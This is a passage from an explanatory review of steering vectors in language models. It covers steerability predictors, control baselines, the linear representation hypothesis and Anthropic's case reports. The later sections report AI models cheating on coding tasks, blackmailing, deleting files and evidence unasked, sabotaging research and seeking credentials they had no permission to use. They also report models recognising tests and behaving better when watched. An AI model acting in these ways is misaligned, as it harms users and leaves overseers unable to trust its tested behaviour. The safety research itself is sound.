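If some behaviours are hard to steer, it would help to know which ones before running the experiment. The best-studied predictor is directional agreement, which measures how far the contrast pairs point the same way. For pair differences d₁ to dₙ with average v, it is the mean cosine between each difference and v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

In the toy example, the two pair differences for anger were (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, 1), and their average was v = (2, −1, 2). The cosines with v are 11 / (3√14) ≈ 0.98 and 7 / (3√6) ≈ 0.95, so the agreement is about 0.97.

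If the differences had been (4, 3, 2) and (0, −5, 2), their average would also be (2, −1, 2), but each would have a cosine of only 9 / (3√29) ≈ 0.56 with it. The second neuron's activation rises by 3 in one pair and falls by 5 in the other, so the average describes neither pair well.

Both datasets give the same steering vector, so adding it to the same model would have the same effect. Agreement therefore can't itself make a vector work and can only be a sign of something else, such as whether the model represents the behaviour similarly across questions.

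Agreement also depends on the number of pairs. A single pair always has an agreement of 1, because its difference is the vector. For n perpendicular differences of equal length, the agreement is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two pairs and 0.1 for a hundred. A value of 0.3 would be poor for a handful of pairs but well above chance for several hundred.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether agreement predicts successful steering. Braun extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. Higher agreement predicted more reliable steering, as did a clearer gap between the positive and negative examples along the vector's direction.

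Braun also made vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others, which suggests that bad wording did not cause most of the failures.

The thesis covers only one model, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports the same relationship in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, tested on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. The correlation between agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in the smaller Gemma model, so a linear fit explains between 40% and 67% of the variation.

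A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82. It divides the squared length of v by the total variance within the two groups of activations:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

For the four toy sentences, ‖v‖² is 9. The angry activations, (3, 0, 4) and (3, 2, 2), have a variance of 1 on the second neuron and 1 on the third. The calm activations, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), vary only on the second neuron, with a variance of 1. The ratio of ‖v‖² to the sum of these variances is 9 / (2 + 1) = 3.

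Part of this correlation may be automatic, because a longer v raises the ratio and also makes the slope steeper by moving activations further at the same multiplier. Agreement doesn't depend on the length of v, so this objection applies less to it.

To find out what the two measures detect, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction. They varied how many other features were active and how much the features overlapped. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely v matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active features, and essentially none with the overlap. So low agreement in real models may mean that the averaging has missed the direction. But the artificial activations contain a single true direction by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a behaviour has no single direction.

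These results are all correlations from multiple-choice questions. None of the studies tested whether agreement also predicts success in free text, where a vector that changes the answer a lot might also do more damage.

### Whether the effect belongs to the named concept

A steering vector can work reliably even if its label is wrong, which is why earlier sections compared steering vectors with random vectors and unrelated emotions. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined how much such comparisons can show, using a vector computed from 128 contrast pairs and meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic.

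Their comparisons don't use vectors of equal length, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Instead they match the average change in the model's predictions on neutral prompts:

κ = average of KL(original probabilities ‖ steered probabilities)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. In the toy model, raising the chance of "furious" from 12% to 51% gives a divergence of about a third. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the effect on sycophancy.

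They then compared the real vector with three kinds of substitute, 320 of each. One kind was completely random, and another was random within the eight main components of the activations. For the third, they took the 128 pair differences, reversed the sign of each with probability one half, and averaged them. Reversing the signs is supposed to remove the concept and keep everything else about how the vector was made.

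The real vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23, in the units of the model's scores. The substitutes did as follows:

| Substitute | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Signs reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

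The real vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016. Luo and colleagues had set a strict threshold of 0.01 in advance, and the vector would have passed at the more usual 0.05.

The last column shows why the third comparison is so hard to pass. In the toy example, the pair differences (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, 1) allow four combinations of signs. Two of them give v and −v. The other two give (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which have cosines of 2/3 and −2/3 with v, so reversing signs hardly removes anger. In Qwen, the four substitutes that beat the real vector were nearly copies of it, with cosines above 0.8.

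Adding more pairs doesn't fix this, because the spread of the cosines depends mainly on how much of each pair difference lies along v, which is nearly the same as directional agreement. When the pairs are more consistent, steering is more likely to work, but this comparison is less able to distinguish the real vector from its substitutes.

Purely random vectors are too easy to beat because they are nearly at right angles to v. On average they had 26% of the real vector's effect, which is how much any disturbance of this size changes the measurement. Across all 960 substitutes, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with v had 73% of the effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Many directions would therefore have passed the usual test of beating random vectors, so passing it can't establish that the researcher has found the concept's direction.

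Like Tan and colleagues, Luo and colleagues also looked at the worst cases. On 7 of the 128 test questions, the real vector moved the model at least 1.5 in the wrong direction, and it failed all three comparisons on this measure. They warn that they don't know how often a good vector would pass, but one for continuing English text in French passed every comparison in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

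The most informative test of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy checks directly whether the model corrects users who are wrong and still agrees with users who are right. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and they measured the result in two ways in each of two models. Steering helped in all four cases when the user was wrong, so a study with only mistaken users would have reported four successes. In three of the four cases, however, steering hurt when the user was right, which suggests the vector made the model contradict users whether or not they were right.

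Three people then rated the models' free-form answers. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, and didn't lower it when the user was right. In Qwen, steering made no clear difference when the user was wrong. But the only good result in the earlier measurements had been in Qwen, so which model the vector seemed to work in depended on the measurement.

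A language model that judged the same answers agreed poorly with the human raters. Its macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the categories of answer and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.56, below the 0.80 the researchers had required. Judging whether an answer corrects a user is harder than judging a text's quality, which may explain why the score was lower than the average of 0.776 in the study of emotional tone. The low score also casts some doubt on AxBench, where a language model gives all the scores.

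### Better data, layers and estimators

Defenders of steering can reply that many of these failures come from particular ways of making a vector, and the AxBench results largely support them. On the 9-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means vector scored 0.24 and a RePS vector scored 0.76, although both methods steer by adding one vector to the activations.

In a similar defence, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench understated the performance of sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and label the features, the features performed nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning. An automatic label describes the texts that activate a feature, but amplifying that feature doesn't necessarily make the model produce the concept in the label, so it's plausible that the original scores reflected a poor choice of features. However, relying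 on labelled data removes part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, and prompting did much better than LoRA on the larger of the two models.

The choice of layer also matters, and the predictors may help with it. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that agreement still correlated with steerability, at 0.65, after they removed the differences between datasets. The remaining variation is mostly between layers and models, so comparing agreement across layers could be a low-compute way to choose one. When they removed the differences between layers instead, the correlation was 0.68. Some behaviours are therefore harder to steer than others even at the same layer, and choosing a better layer won't help with those.

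The evidence that better training data would help is weaker. Results differed little across Braun's seven types of prompt, though Braun computed all the vectors with the same simple average. More carefully matched pairs might do better, but AxBench does not settle this. Wu and colleagues added pairs of responses to the same instructions, one with the concept and one without. They used these pairs to train the new vectors, but took the difference-of-means score from the original benchmark.

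None of these improvements has yet resolved the problem with individual inputs. RePS raises an average score over concepts and instructions, and that average could rise while the vector still made some answers worse. A higher score also doesn't show that the vector represents the concept it is named after. If the training examples contained only users who were wrong, gradient descent could produce a vector for contradicting the user instead of one for honesty, because both would fit the examples equally well.

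## Theory: why adding a vector works and where the explanation fails

The usual explanation for why steering works is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If a model represents anger this way, adding the anger direction to an activation should affect the later layers much as angry text would.

### The linear representation hypothesis

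Chris Olah of Anthropic divided the hypothesis into two claims in July 2024, and Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes them in order to attack both:

- **Intensity as scaling.** The length of the vector along a direction represents how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a text is probably about Monday but could be about another day, the model adds a shorter Monday vector.
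- **Combination as addition.** The model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing.

Together, the two claims say that the activation for a text t is

h(t) = f₁(t)v₁ + f₂(t)v₂ + f₃(t)v₃ + …

where v_i is the direction for concept i and f_i(t) is its intensity, which is zero for nearly all concepts in any one text. Adding αv₁ then turns f₁ into f₁ + α and leaves the other intensities alone, which is what researchers want from steering.

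*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. In the weak form, models represent some concepts as directions, while in the strong form they represent everything this way, so a complete list of directions would fully describe the model. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported because researchers have found many directions that reliably affect behaviour. But finding more of them doesn't establish the strong form, because a search for directions finds only the concepts that have them. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

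Steering for anger requires only that the model has a direction for anger. The strong form matters more to someone who hopes to make a model safe by listing all its directions and checking each one.

### More directions than neurons

A space with 1,600 dimensions can contain at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

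The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.025 when d is 1,600. A set of 20,000 random directions has about 200 million pairs, and on average fewer than one pair would have a cosine above 0.15 or below −0.15. So a model could have over twelve times as many directions as dimensions, with very little overlap between any two.

The overlaps still matter for steering, because adding αv₁ also changes the dot product with every other direction by α times that direction's cosine with v₁. Overlaps cause few problems in ordinary text because only a few concepts are active at once, and many feed-forward units stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, which filters out small amounts of interference.

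A large steering vector can push the interference past the threshold. Suppose the direction for courtrooms has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for anger, and a unit that responds to courtrooms switches on when its input exceeds 0.3. A text with an anger intensity of 1 contributes 0.1, so the unit stays off. Adding 5 units of anger contributes 0.5 more and switches the unit on, even if the text has nothing to do with courtrooms. This simplified picture suggests that some side effects of steering could appear suddenly as the strength increases.

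### Why the difference of means should work

If the formula for h(t) is right, the difference of means is

v = Σ (average f_i with the concept − average f_i without it) v_i

For good contrast pairs, every difference in brackets is close to zero except the one for the concept of interest. The sum is then roughly a multiple of that concept's direction, so the researcher doesn't need to know the other concepts' directions.

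The formula also suggests that the method should fail when a behaviour has no single direction, because the average may then point in a direction that fits none of the examples. Braun and colleagues interpret the failures they found this way.

Another argument is that these vectors are natural, in that they come from differences between activations the model really produces. Hewitt attributes a version of this argument to a 2026 post by Africa on the intuitions behind steering vectors. One way to spell it out is to write the steered activation, at a multiplier of 1, as

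h' = (h − average calm activation) + average angry activation

Adding the vector keeps whatever distinguishes the current text from the average calm text, and replaces the calm average with the angry one. The later layers processed many angry texts during training, so they should be able to handle the result. We can no longer expect this at a multiplier of 10, because the activation ends up far beyond the angry average.

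Hewitt finds some merit in the argument but isn't persuaded. He points out that averages in high-dimensional spaces are themselves odd, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, as Wu and colleagues' results on AxBench also suggest.

### Lexical mediation

The hypothesis doesn't explain why changing emotional arousal should alter how often a model refuses harmful requests. Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation, in which steering changes the probabilities of a few words that commit the model to refusing or complying, and the rest of the answer follows from those words.

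In Llama 3.1 8B, the phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and no compliant answers, while "Here" appeared in 19.1% of compliant answers. The researchers picked out 21 such signature tokens. The output weights of the refusal tokens are slightly lower in valence and arousal than those of the compliance tokens, so raising either should favour the compliance tokens.

Steering along the arousal axis had the expected effect on responses to harmful requests:

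| Steering strength | Probability that the answer starts with a refusal token | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The numbers in the two columns would also rise and fall together if the earlier layers determined whether to refuse and "I can't" only expressed the result. To test whether the words themselves matter, the researchers saved the scores of the 21 signature tokens at the start of the answer and held them fixed at every later position. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random tokens changed nothing, so refusal depends heavily on the signature tokens.

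It is less clear whether steering works through these scores. With steering at −0.10, fixing the scores lowered refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the steering effect collapsed. But steering raised refusals by only 3.5 percentage points when the scores could vary (from 86.5% to 90.0%) and by 18 points when they were fixed (from 26.0% to 44.0%). If steering worked only by changing these scores later in the answer, fixing them should have removed its effect. Perhaps the saved scores already included the effect of steering on the first token.

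The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may also contribute. Lexical mediation is most plausible for behaviours that a few opening words can determine, such as refusing. It's harder to apply to Claude's cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the model sometimes reasoned methodically and without emotional language before taking a shortcut.

### Weekdays and months

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The months form another circle. If Monday is day 0, then day k lies at about

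(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in a plane within the activation space. The researchers count a feature as irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude could be two separate features. The coordinates of a weekday can't be, because each limits the other: if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

The circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane and a linear probe can read the day from it. But a fixed steering vector can fail here, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the one from Thursday to Friday. The seven "one day later" vectors add up to zero, so a difference of means computed from these seven contrast pairs would be the zero vector, even though the model represents every day clearly.

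The task requires a rotation, where the vector to add depends on the current activation. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* proposes a method that adds such activation-dependent vectors. In toy classification tasks, the method outperformed fixed vectors when the required change was complex, but needed more data than fixed vectors when the change was simple.

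To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation to a different starting day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. The later layers must therefore use the position on the circle.

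A model that represents months in a circle doesn't necessarily count around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model has a circle for months, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks, and the mechanism's components repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal addition, instead of every 12.

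It is also unclear whether the points between two days mean anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that researchers should look for the right geometry rather than the right direction. When they steered along a curve through the seven days at a layer near the model's output, the predictions changed smoothly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous ring.

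If the ring were continuous, the point halfway between two days might represent a time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly in a direction off the ring.

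These experiments also partly support the linear representation hypothesis. When a sentence could have meant either of two days, the activation usually stayed in line with one day and moved 21–27% closer to the centre, rather than to a point between the two days. This is roughly what "intensity as scaling" predicts. When the researchers put different text before the weekday, the activations for all seven days shifted by roughly the same vector, as "combination as addition" predicts. The finding of separate states may not apply to continuous concepts, such as colour, which the researchers leave for future work.

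### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt's counterexamples, published in November 2026, challenge both parts of the hypothesis more directly. His first experiment concerns intensity as scaling:

1. Take four unrelated tasks, one of which is to make the model write with negative sentiment.
2. Use a single vector v with four strengths, α₁ to α₄, one for each task.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust v so that adding α_i v makes good responses to task i more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much.
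4. Add v at each strength and check what the model does.

The resulting single direction steered for four different tasks, each at its own strength. Adding a larger multiple of it produced a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained a vector v₁ that steers for one task and a vector v₂ that steers for another. Under combination as addition, v₁ + v₂ should steer for both, but it steered for a third task unrelated to either.

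Small networks can do the same thing. Suppose x is the amount of v₁ in an activation, y is the amount of v₂, and a feed-forward block contains three units, one for each task:

unit 1 = max(0, x − y)

unit 2 = max(0, y − x)

unit 3 = max(0, x + y − 1)

Adding v₁ alone (x = 1, y = 0) activates only unit 1, and adding v₂ alone activates only unit 2. Adding both sets units 1 and 2 to 0 and unit 3 to 1. A few more units can make the effect depend on how strongly a vector is added. For example, max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) equals 1 when x is 1 but 0 when x is 2 or more.

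The toy network does this because its weights were chosen for the purpose. Hewitt's result is more surprising because he found vectors with these properties in ordinary language models without changing their weights.

### Whether the trained vectors are natural

One objection is that gradient descent optimised the vector to produce exactly this behaviour. With thousands of coordinates to adjust, it may have found a combination of values that no text would produce. If so, the experiments show how the later layers respond to unusual inputs, but little about how the model represents negative sentiment.

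Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to consider a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature more natural, and he again cites how effectively trained vectors steer. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that this may be possible.

Hewitt's point about performance is weak evidence that the vectors are natural, because gradient descent selects a vector for its effect on the output, and a vector could have that effect without resembling anything the model normally computes. Olah's two claims are about how a model represents the concepts it has, and they don't require every direction that someone might add to mean one thing. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore accept both experiments and still believe that anger has a direction. Hewitt says his results don't rule out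 some directions being truly linear, so the weak form of the hypothesis could still be true.

His practical warning is harder to dismiss, because researchers often steer at strengths that ordinary text doesn't produce. Turner and colleagues' anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations they added it to, and at that strength even a difference of means isn't natural. So a vector that works at one strength may do something else at another, and two vectors that work separately need testing together. Van der Weij and colleagues had difficulty merging five vectors, which is consistent with his warning, though less dramatic.

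The weekday study suggests that an activation could be called "natural" if small changes to it have little effect on later layers. Earlier work found that activations from ordinary text tend to have this property, and Gupta and colleagues found seven regions around the ring where it holds, one for each day. Someone could check whether Hewitt's steered activations fall in similar regions. If they don't, that would support the objection, but not conclusively, because Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

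### Many directions for one behaviour

Hewitt found one direction with several effects. In 2024, a researcher mentored by Turner reported the reverse in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, where more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, each make a model write code.

Perpendicular vectors can't all be the direction for code, but they might all make the model write code by overlapping slightly with that direction. The overlap is limited because the squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any given direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors overlap with it equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, and must be at least about 28 times as long as a vector along the true direction to push equally far along it. If the vectors don't work through this overlap, the model must have several routes from a changed activation to writing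 code.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested on a larger scale whether steering vectors represent the concepts they steer toward. If a steering vector for apple trees represents apple trees, the features a sparse autoencoder finds in it should include the one for apple trees. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time.

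Shukla treats this as a failure of the linear representation hypothesis, but the test also depends on the autoencoder. Researchers train autoencoders on whole activations, not on steering vectors, and a feature's label can be wrong or cover only part of a concept. The result suggests that the two methods find different directions, but it is weaker evidence that neither finds the right one.

The same vector can work on one input and fail on the next, which needs a different explanation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes that a concept has a central axis and, at right angles to it, a plane with a sensitive and a non-sensitive sector, so success depends on more than the position along the axis. This would explain why one global direction gives uneven results. However, a hypothesis with an extra plane can fit more patterns of success and failure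 than one with a single direction, so it needs testing on new inputs.

### From steering to the model's own computation

Even if a direction reliably produces a behaviour, the unsteered model may not use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how an intervention can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway. The paper uses activation patching, which replaces part of an activation from one input with the corresponding part from another.

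A model with two neurons can show the problem. Suppose the first neuron is 1 for angry texts and 0 for calm ones, but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is always 0 in ordinary text, so a calm text gives (0, 0) and an angry one gives (1, 0).

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 0.71 with the angry activation and 0 with the calm one. Patching the calm activation along v raises its dot product to 0.71 and turns it into (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is no longer 0, so the output changes. This seems to show that the model uses v to represent anger, but neither neuron both responds to anger and affects the output. If we instead copy over the whole angry activation, (1, 0), the second neuron stays at 0 and the output doesn't change.

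Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a feed-forward layer of a language model, but they think the problem is less likely in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes whether "illusion" is the right word. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the problem can still occur when the change is small. In the toy example, patching along v moves the activation by 0.71, less than the distance of 1 between the calm and angry activations.

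Conversely, *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a finding by Konrad and colleagues that a linear classifier can identify a question's moral framing from a model's activations, even though this information has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

A successful steering experiment therefore shows that adding the vector changes the model's behaviour at the tested layer and strength, on similar inputs. It also shows that the later layers can produce the behaviour from the changed activation, which is useful for controlling the model. To show that the unsteered model uses the direction, researchers need evidence that the activation moves along it when the concept is present, that a change no larger than this natural movement affects the output, and that removing the movement weakens the behaviour. Steering vectors can be much larger than the natural movement. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' vector,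 for example, was about ten times as large as Qwen's natural movement towards task badness.

A failed search for a direction also does not show that a model lacks the concept. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through many possible continuations before it moves. It may choose a move because of the outcome of the whole search, without any single activation that represents the reason. Smith calls this tacit representation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and suggests that a system could pursue a goal in the same way. A search for a deception direction could therefore reveal a danger but could not rule one out.

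## Case reports from companies' own models

Most of the experiments so far used open-weight models. A developer can also steer its own closed models. Anthropic has published several accounts of doing so, first as a public demonstration and later as part of safety testing.

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll, and its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*).

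The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge came from a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, and the largest had about 34 million features. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge, in several languages, and more weakly to other bridges and landmarks. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

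To amplify the feature, the researchers held it at a fixed value, which they call clamping. If f is the feature's current value, c the chosen value and d the feature's direction, clamping changes the activation to

h' = h + (c − f)d

Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value it had reached in the autoencoder's training data. They did this at every token, leaving unchanged the other features and the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's announcement does not give the strength used in the public version.

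Adding a difference-of-means vector moves every activation by the same amount, whereas clamping moves it by an amount that depends on the feature's current value, f. This makes little difference at such a high strength. If the feature's highest natural value is 1, clamping it at 10 adds 10 times the feature's direction, d, to the activations for a text unrelated to the bridge, and 9d for a text that activates the feature as strongly as possible. More importantly, finding this direction didn't require collecting texts with and without the bridge, as a difference of means would. The direction was still spread over many neurons, and Anthropic describes it as a "specific combination of neurons".

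Templeton and colleagues also compared seven features that had steered the model successfully with difference-of-means directions for the same concepts, each computed from only one or two examples. The two methods worked about equally well for gender bias and agreement, but only the features worked for the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The comparison favours the features because the researchers chose ones already known to work. They acknowledge that with more examples, other methods might do as well or better, as the difference of means did in AxBench.

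The researchers usually had to clamp features outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while clamping changes only one. At 100 times the natural maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Golden Gate Claude therefore shows that the feature can control the topic, but is weaker evidence of how Claude uses the feature in ordinary text.

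A feature for errors in code responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same typo in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped the feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum, the model was given code with a real bug and predicted the output that the correct code would have produced.

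### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Anthropic has since used steering to check its own safety tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, the test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety released with it, describes an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing the model's recognition of tests.

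The researchers subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single contrast pair, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

They ran the steered model on several sets of invented situations that tempt it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct:

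| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the 100 tempting situations, all 14 vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, but most raised its rate of misaligned actions only to 1–5% or not at all. So recognising tests seems to explain some of the model's good behaviour, but not most of its improvement over Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

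As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features of the same length as the ten they had selected. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. But the control doesn't match the four contrast-pair vectors, which had different lengths. Random features, like random vectors, are also probably too weak a comparison. A stricter control would suppress a feature relevant to the situation but not to testing, such as one for office email.

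Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effects it could while keeping the text coherent. The 8–9% is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of how often Claude would misbehave if it believed a situation was real.

The steering may also have had effects besides making Claude less likely to recognise the test. In one run, Claude deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, which the unsteered model rarely does when it takes misaligned actions. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made Claude take whatever actions were available without considering whether they were right, or may have impaired its reasoning. Anthropic also can't rule out that some vectors represent ethical behaviour as well as tests, but considers this less likely because neither the contrast pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or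 bad conduct.

To find out whether the features matter without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four of the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Recognizing a test also need not involve scheming, since, as Anthropic points out, it could simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

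### Test awareness in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6, using steered versions of its automated audits and of tests for agentic misalignment, deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. The main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in the audits, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Effects elsewhere were limited.

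The passage Mowshowitz quotes acknowledges two readings of this result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly from signs that a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users, and the steering removed a useful check. Mowshowitz also reports, with some qualification, that steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests but had little effect on awareness it didn't mention. If so, the experiment may understate the influence of test awareness.

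Anthropic estimated how often Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, recognises a test without mentioning it. It used directions derived from contrasting prompts, along with a separate tool that describes activations in words. After it removed audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, 7.6% of the remaining turns showed awareness of a test, which the model mostly did not mention. Another 9.4% were ambiguous.

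Anthropic writes in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### When relaxed models do more damage

The Mythos Preview card also describes an experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files the user never asked the model to delete. The researchers took transcripts of real coding sessions inside Anthropic, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had an earlier version of the model continue them with various vectors added or subtracted.

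Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased the model's destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" reduced them, probably because these emotions and traits made the model stop and think more often before acting.

In the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. The difference may be that Sonnet 4.5 was under pressure, whereas this model was careless. Calm might help with pressure but make carelessness worse, so a developer who strengthened it in all situations could reduce one kind of failure and increase another.

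This experiment is also better supported than most by measurements of the unsteered model. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, before destructive actions than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. However, the published effects are differences between adding and subtracting a vector, so they don't show how much each contributed.

In another case, adding a feature did not have the effect its label suggested. The model had been searching for login credentials that it had no permission to use, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" seemed a likely cause. Subtracting the feature stopped the search, and the model went about the task by ordinary means. But adding it also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and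 that the disapproval has the stronger effect at higher steering strengths. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering suppressed it.

### The Assistant Axis

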